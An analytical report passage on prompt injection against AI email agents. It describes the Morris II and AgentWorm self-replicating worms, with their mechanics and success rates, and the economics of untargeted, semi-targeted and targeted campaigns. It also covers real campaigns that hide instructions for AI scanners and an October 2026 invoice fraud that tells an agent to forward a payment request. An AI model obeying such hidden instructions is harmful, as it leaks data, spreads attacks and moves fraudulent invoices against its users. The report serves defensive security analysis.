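Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such an attack and named it Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988. It targets an email assistant that stores all its mail and, when a new message arrives, retrieves the most relevant stored emails to help it write a reply. The attack works in four steps:

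1. The attacker sends an email containing instructions, and the assistant stores it.
2. Someone else writes to the same user. The assistant retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine ones.
3. Following the instructions, the model copies them into its reply and adds contact details from the other emails.
4. The assistant sends the reply. The recipient's assistant stores it, and the process can begin again.

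The researchers tested the attack on an assistant they had written, using 50 real emails from one author's account and two models, Gemini Pro and GPT-4. They varied how many stored emails the assistant retrieved for each reply, from five to 50. With Gemini and at most 15 emails, the model always copied the instructions and leaked some data, but the assistant retrieved the attacker's email only 5 to 10 percent of the time. With 35 or more, the assistant retrieved the attacker's email at least 65 percent of the time, but the model followed its instructions at most 30 percent of the time. The worm spread best between these extremes, infecting a new assistant about once in every two to five emails received. GPT-4 showed a similar trade-off, though it still followed the instructions 30 to 50 percent of the time with larger numbers of emails.

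In a second version, an image in the email led the assistant to forward the message immediately, without waiting for anyone to write. Both versions worked only if the assistant could send mail without approval.

A later version of the study used 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in one configuration, about one in five of the replies infected a new assistant. It stresses that this result shows such a worm is feasible, and that nobody had observed one on public email. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that each infected assistant infected 20 more within one to three days.

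That speed depends on every simulated correspondent having the same vulnerable kind of assistant. A worm keeps growing only if each infected agent infects, on average, more than one other. Suppose an infected agent emails 100 contacts, 2 percent of whom use an agent. If the injection works on 1 percent of those agents, and a quarter of the agents that obey can send mail without approval, the first agent will infect an average of 0.005 others and the worm will die out almost immediately. An ordinary phishing email sent to the same contacts was expected to yield about two more accounts. For now, an attacker with a compromised mailbox would spread an attack far better by deceiving people than by targeting their agents.

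The worm would start to grow if, for example, each infected agent emailed 100 contacts, half of them had agents, 5 percent of those agents obeyed, and half of those that obeyed could send mail freely. Each infected agent would then infect 1.25 others. The worm could reach that point much sooner inside a company that gives everyone the same agent than among the public. If a text worked on every copy and a quarter of the copies could send mail without approval, one infected agent that emailed 100 colleagues would infect 25. Radware warned of this kind of spread inside organisations when it announced ZombieAgent.

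Research from 2026 also tests agents that the researchers didn't write themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' AgentWorm, a message in a shared chat channel gets an OpenClaw agent to write the attacker's instructions into a file it loads at every start, and the agent then passes them on to other agents it interacts with. Across 2,250 trials, 63 percent of attacks succeeded, rising to 82 percent when the attack came through a malicious add-on. The attacking agent could send persuasive follow-up messages if the target didn't comply at first, which a single mass email can't do.

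AgentWorm spread through as many as five agents in a row, but it weakened along the way, mostly because models paraphrased the text as they passed it on. To find attacks that would survive paraphrasing, Zha and Wang used one model to write them, another to summarise and paraphrase them as an agent would, and a third to judge whether the result still worked. Both teams studied agents in chat channels, where a message can reach many other agents at once, so their results may not apply to email.

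OpenAI has found the same behaviour in its own models. Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026) reports that the company disclosed it on 25 September and had seen no effects outside simulated tool use. In one example, described in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email made the assistant reply in Spanish and quote the whole message, so the reply carried the same instructions to the next reader. That test used the small GPT-5.4-mini, but GPT-5.5 was vulnerable to a more complicated version involving the chat service Slack. OpenAI now trains its models against injections that copy themselves. A successful worm would also give developers many examples to work from, because every infected message contains the injected text.

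### When each way of sending pays best

Untargeted sending pays best when the same text works on a widely used product without details about the recipient, filters don't recognise the text, and following up a success costs cents. It also suits thefts that are complete as soon as the agent acts, such as those of blackmail material or gift cards, because later detection can't undo them and the attacker needs no money mule. Attackers should expect to lose the method, so it has to be cheap to replace or rely on a flaw that is already close to being fixed. With an agent share of around 2 percent and low success rates on current models, few campaigns would meet these conditions in late 2026.

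Semi-targeted sending pays best when the attacker can tell which addresses have agents without knowing much about each one. Customer-service addresses are good candidates, since many of their agents do similar work and have to accept mail from strangers. If every address on the list had an agent, delivering 2,000 emails would produce the same five compromises as delivering 100,000 at random. With the other assumptions unchanged, sending would cost $1.20 instead of $60, turning a loss of $35 into a profit of about $24. The attacker would also avoid 98,000 people who might report the email. But the list would have to cost less than about an eighth of a cent per address, unless the attacker could reuse it or had an email text that succeeded more often.

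Targeted sending pays best when one victim is worth a lot, or when the attack uses a method that would be hard to replace. The attacker can learn who the victim's colleagues and suppliers are, and can revise the message if the agent replies, as Zenity's researchers did. But an attacker who spends $500 studying one company's agent, with a 10 percent chance of success, needs to make more than $5,000 from a successful attack to profit on average. An agent that can pay invoices or search a large company's files could be worth that much, but most personal inboxes probably aren't.

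## What attackers have sent to email agents so far

Criminals have been hiding text meant for AI models in phishing emails since at least August 2025. Most published examples target the software that screens email, and only one well-documented criminal campaign seems to have included instructions for an agent to carry out.

How much an attacker gains depends on which program reads the email. An attacker who fools a security scanner or a summarising assistant still has to deceive a person, but an agent that can forward messages, send replies or make payments may do what the attacker wants by itself.

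### Text for the security scanner

A phishing email sent to Gmail users in August 2025 contained hidden text resembling instructions to an AI model. The researcher who analysed it thought the text was aimed at the AI tools that security teams use to sort suspicious emails, but acknowledged that it might be meaningless noise or a false trail, according to TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*.

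SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email sent on 6 September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com and contained hidden instructions for a language model to classify it as benign. The attacker also added irrelevant comments in several languages, probably to confuse scanners that check an email's language.

Other hidden text contains no instructions. In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime Security described two such emails that the company had caught. One, a fake cloud-storage renewal notice, contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter in zero-size type. The other, a fake health-insurance announcement, contained a passage from an online romance novel in almost the same colour as the background. The attackers apparently hoped that a scanner would mistake the emails for a newsletter or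 fiction that the recipient had subscribed to.

Bertiger and Wescott call this prompt injection, but newsletter text contains no instructions for a model. It is closer to the padding that spammers used against statistical filters long before language models existed. The label matters when comparing counts. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool scanners made up almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing. Bertiger and Wescott put the kind that makes headlines, text that tries to make a model break its rules, at less than 1 percent. Much of what Sublime counted as prompt injection may therefore have contained no instruction.

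Scholten and Filar also analysed an email whose visible text asked the recipient to review a shared document before a deadline. The link led through several redirects to a counterfeit login page. After a long blank space came a passage written as if by an AI assistant, explaining how it used information about the user's open browser tabs and saying that it ignored embedded commands. Scholten and Filar think the attacker wanted a scanner to adopt the passage as its own reasoning and overlook the phishing link.

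This could work. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models identify who is speaking more by the style of a text than by its label. But the attacker's passage breaks off mid-sentence and contains no request for a verdict. The attacker may have pasted in stray output from an AI tool. Scholten and Filar also suggest that part of the passage could be a marker that identifies a phishing kit, the ready-made software that many criminals use to run a campaign.

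Attackers have a good financial reason to target scanners first. In the illustrative phishing campaign, if hidden text raised the share of emails delivered from 10 to 11 percent, the attacker's profit would rise by $100, compared with $25 from adding an injection for agents. Nearly every email has to pass a filter, but only 2 percent of the inboxes in that example have an agent.

The trick helps only against scanners that use AI to judge an email's content, and the hidden text may make other filters more likely to flag the email. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott reported seeing "a few dozen" unique cases in a single week, but added, "We did not see it work." That statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a security company may never learn about the emails that got past its scanner.

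### Text for the assistant

By autumn 2026, security companies were also reporting text written for the assistants that people use to read their mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 7 October that Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and an AI assistant. Five days later, Malwarebytes published Arntz's (2026) warning, *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*. KnowBe4 warns in *Are Your AI Assistants the Next Attack Surface?* that injections can get past an assistant's safeguards and compromise the data in an inbox.

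Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* describes the hidden text as an addition to scams that Australia's cyber security agency already tracks. The agency says criminals often target small businesses because they tend to approve payments and changes to bank details without an independent check. An assistant that wrongly labelled an invoice legitimate could do more damage at such a business than at a company that phones every new supplier.

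Security companies don't agree on what to call these attacks, which makes their reports hard to compare. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* calls an injection "direct" if it tries to make an agent act and "indirect" if it tries to change a scanner's verdict. KnowBe4 uses "indirect" for attacks on inbox assistants, and Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) uses it for attacks on agents through the content they read. A reported rise in "indirect" injection could therefore mean more attempts to get past filters or more attempts to hijack agents, depending on the definition used.

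### The invoices of 22 October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Sublime Security observed an invoice fraud email with hidden text intended to make an agent forward the email. It published its findings on 26 October as *Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents*, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign in detail.

The visible part of the emails was ordinary fraud. They contained invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the recipient's company. Most recipients were financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. An expiring 10 percent discount gave them a reason to hurry, and a fake reply chain made the request look like part of an existing conversation.

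The attacker hid the instruction by formatting that part of the email to be invisible and by writing it in special characters that mail programs don't display, each standing for one ordinary letter. The decoded instruction was to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to an address at the target company that, judging by its name, belonged to accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers.

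The address also contained a plus sign followed by a variation on the controller's username. Many mail systems ignore the text between the plus sign and the @, so the addition wouldn't necessarily affect delivery. Trent takes the addition as a sign that the attacker had researched each company. The rest of the address may have been a guess, and the forwarded email would probably have bounced if the company had no mailbox of that name.

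Forwarding an invoice within a company could be harmful even though no data leaves and the agent pays nobody. Accounts payable would receive the invoice from the controller's own account, with what looks like the chief executive's approval in the thread below. Trent points out that this could be enough to put the invoice into a payment queue or start an automated process.

An agent that can email only colleagues could still carry out this attack. So could an agent at a company that follows Microsoft's advice to have employees forward invoices to the Payables Agent. That advice assumes the employee has looked at the invoice first. If the controller's agent forwards the invoice, it comes from an employee's account even though nobody has looked at it.

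Someone in accounts payable still has to approve the invoice, unless the company has automated that too. The agent would replace only the controller's judgment, but the clerk who received the invoice might trust it more because it seemed to come from the controller.

Sublime tried the email on several models. According to Trent, some didn't mention the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. None of those responses would have moved the invoice. A model that didn't mention the text may have read it and left it out of its answer, or may never have received it, because some software removes invisible characters. The results are also a poor guide to how often an agent with a forwarding tool would have followed the hidden instructions.

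This campaign was targeted because a successful fraud would bring in $79,200 after the discount, compared with $500 for a theft in the illustrative phishing campaign. If researching each company cost $100, the attacker would recover that cost if about one company in 790 paid, ignoring recalled payments and the cost of an account to receive the money. The hidden instruction added almost nothing to the cost and gave the attacker another way to get the invoice to someone who might pay it.

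The instruction may also have made the fraud easier to catch, because Sublime's detection relied partly on the hidden text and invisible characters. It also picked up the invented thread and the request for money from a first-time sender. Sublime had a commercial interest in publicising the case, because it had announced its own protection against email injection the day before it observed the campaign. The details are specific enough to be credible, but one campaign reported by one company gives little idea of how common such emails are.

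### Ten thousand attempts in four weeks

The best available count comes from Microsoft, whose Defender software caught almost 10,000 attempts at prompt injection by email in four weeks (Touil, 2026, *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks*).

Ordinary phishing is far more common. Roughly four phishing emails in a million contained an injection that Microsoft recognised. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) counts about 7.3 billion phishing threats in email from July to September 2026. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion in the first quarter and, according to its report on the second quarter, 7.6 billion in the second. At the third quarter's average rate, four weeks would bring about 2.2 billion phishing threats, so 10,000 injection attempts would amount to 4.5 per million. At September's higher rate of nearly 3 billion for the month, the figure would be 3.6 per million.

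The true rate could be much higher. Microsoft offers its injection filter only to organisations on its more expensive plans, while the phishing total probably covers many more mailboxes. The filter will also miss some injections. If it covered a tenth of the relevant mailboxes and recognised a tenth of the injections sent to them, the true rate would be 100 times as high, but still only about 400 per million phishing emails, or one in 2,500.

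Some of the 10,000 may not have been criminal. When Microsoft searched its customers' email for the kind of invisible characters used in the October invoices, most of the early matches were harmless. Some came from security software, and others from researchers forwarding or testing such messages. The search also flagged emails containing the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which use the same invisible characters. Microsoft's injection filter may be better at excluding such cases, but false alarms can easily inflate any count of rare events.

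Microsoft 365 takes in about 90 billion emails a week, so 10,000 attempts in four weeks is one for every 36 million emails. If anyone had sent a recognisable injection to millions of inboxes in those weeks, the count would probably be much higher. Microsoft could have missed such a campaign if its other filters had stopped the emails first, or if the text had looked like normal correspondence. But the count fits better with small campaigns, experiments and tests.

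The number of injection attempts could rise quickly if criminals no longer had to write the injections themselves. Many already rent their phishing tools. Microsoft linked 8.9 million phishing messages to a single rental service, Tycoon2FA, in February 2026, about 900 times the number of injection attempts Microsoft caught in a period of the same length. A service of that size could put an injection into millions of emails by adding it to a template. But disrupting one service can also affect many criminals at once, because they depend on the same supplier. After an operation against Tycoon2FA in March, the number of messages linked to it fell by 99.8 percent, to about 21,000 in July.

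Malicious emails can also reach an inbox after a filter has detected them. In the third quarter, Microsoft found about 129 million malicious messages that falsely used the addresses of well-known business services, such as the document-signing company DocuSign. Many reached their recipients because an organisation or user had set up an exception that overrode Microsoft's protections. Companies make such exceptions to avoid missing genuine contracts and invoices, which are also emails they might want an agent to handle.

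### Two million emails a day with invisible characters

From February to May 2026, a far larger phishing campaign used the same invisible characters as the October invoices, but apparently not to instruct an AI. Microsoft found it while looking for prompt injection. The search for these characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign peaked at 2.37 million messages on 26 February.

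The emails offered business loans and credit, and came from about 150 domains with names containing words such as "capital" and "funding". The attackers sent them through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing service. They sent almost nothing at weekends, which suggests scheduled bulk sending. Weekday volume had fallen by about 80 percent by late March, and use of the characters dropped sharply after 15 May, although the wider campaign continued without them.

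Microsoft examined a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The attackers had put a single invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". A person would see the normal word, but a filter searching for it might miss it. Filters that use machine learning often split text into short pieces, so the character could stop them from recognising the word too. Messages outside the sample could have contained instructions, but evading filters is an obvious reason to break up a keyword in a loan offer.

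The trick seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own customers. Other protections, such as checks on sender reputation and links, flagged more than 99 percent of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. But 1 percent of the messages on the campaign's peak day would have been 23,700, more than twice the number of injection attempts Microsoft later caught in four weeks.

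The campaign was another attempt to use invisible characters to get an ordinary scam past a filter. Treating those characters as proof of prompt injection would have meant reporting more than two million attacks on AI in a single day. Defenders can counter both uses by removing the characters before a filter or an AI model processes the email. Because legitimate mail rarely contains them, they can also help a filter identify emails to block.

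### Attempts, successes and money taken

The table sorts the observed emails by the reader the attacker seems to have had in mind.

| Intended reader | When | Visible lure | Hidden content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security scanner, probably | August 2025 | Phishing email to Gmail users | Text resembling instructions to an AI | TechNadu |
| Security scanner | September 2025 | Booking.com invoice | Instruction to rate the email benign | SC Media |
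| Security scanner | Reported May 2026 | Cloud storage and health insurance | Newsletter and novel text | Bertiger and Wescott |
| Security scanner, probably | Reported June 2026 | Shared document | Imitation of an assistant's reasoning | Scholten and Filar |
| Spam and phishing filters | February to May 2026 | Business loans | Invisible characters inside words | Microsoft |
| Person and assistant | Reported October 2026 | Phishing email | Instructions to an assistant | Mascellino |
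| Person and agent that can act | October 2026 | Invoice for about $88,000 | Instruction to forward the email | Trent |

The emails in the table are evidence only of attempts. An attempt succeeds only if a model follows the hidden instructions, and even then the attacker may not earn anything. If an agent had forwarded one of the October invoices and the clerk had rejected it, the injection would have worked without making the attacker any money.

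The security company Darktrace wrote on 1 May 2026 that prompt injection had only a handful of confirmed victims, in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler*. That figure covers prompt injection in general, so some of the victims may not have been attacked by email, and some may have lost data rather than money. There seems to be no public report of a criminal taking money by emailing instructions that an agent followed.

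A company could easily fail to recognise how such a theft happened. If a clerk paid one of the October invoices, the company would discover that the invoice was false and had been forwarded from the controller's account. It might blame the controller or suspect a stolen password. To identify the real cause, an investigator would need the original email, including its invisible characters, and a log showing that the agent had forwarded it.

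However, the small number of known attempts could explain the lack of confirmed thefts even if detection were good. If all 10,000 emails had reached their recipients, they would have compromised an average of 0.1 agents, or about one every nine months at that volume, assuming an agent share of 2 percent, a success rate of 0.21 percent and a useful permission in a quarter of cases. With the weaker agents and broader permissions considered earlier, the total would have been 57. If the attacker could cash out 5 percent of those, about three would have produced money.

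Attackers who choose their recipients could do better than these averages, since a financial controller at a company that automates its invoices is more likely than most people to have an agent. But attackers have made so few attempts that they might have stolen almost nothing even if the attack worked well on many agents, so the lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that email agents can resist a larger campaign.
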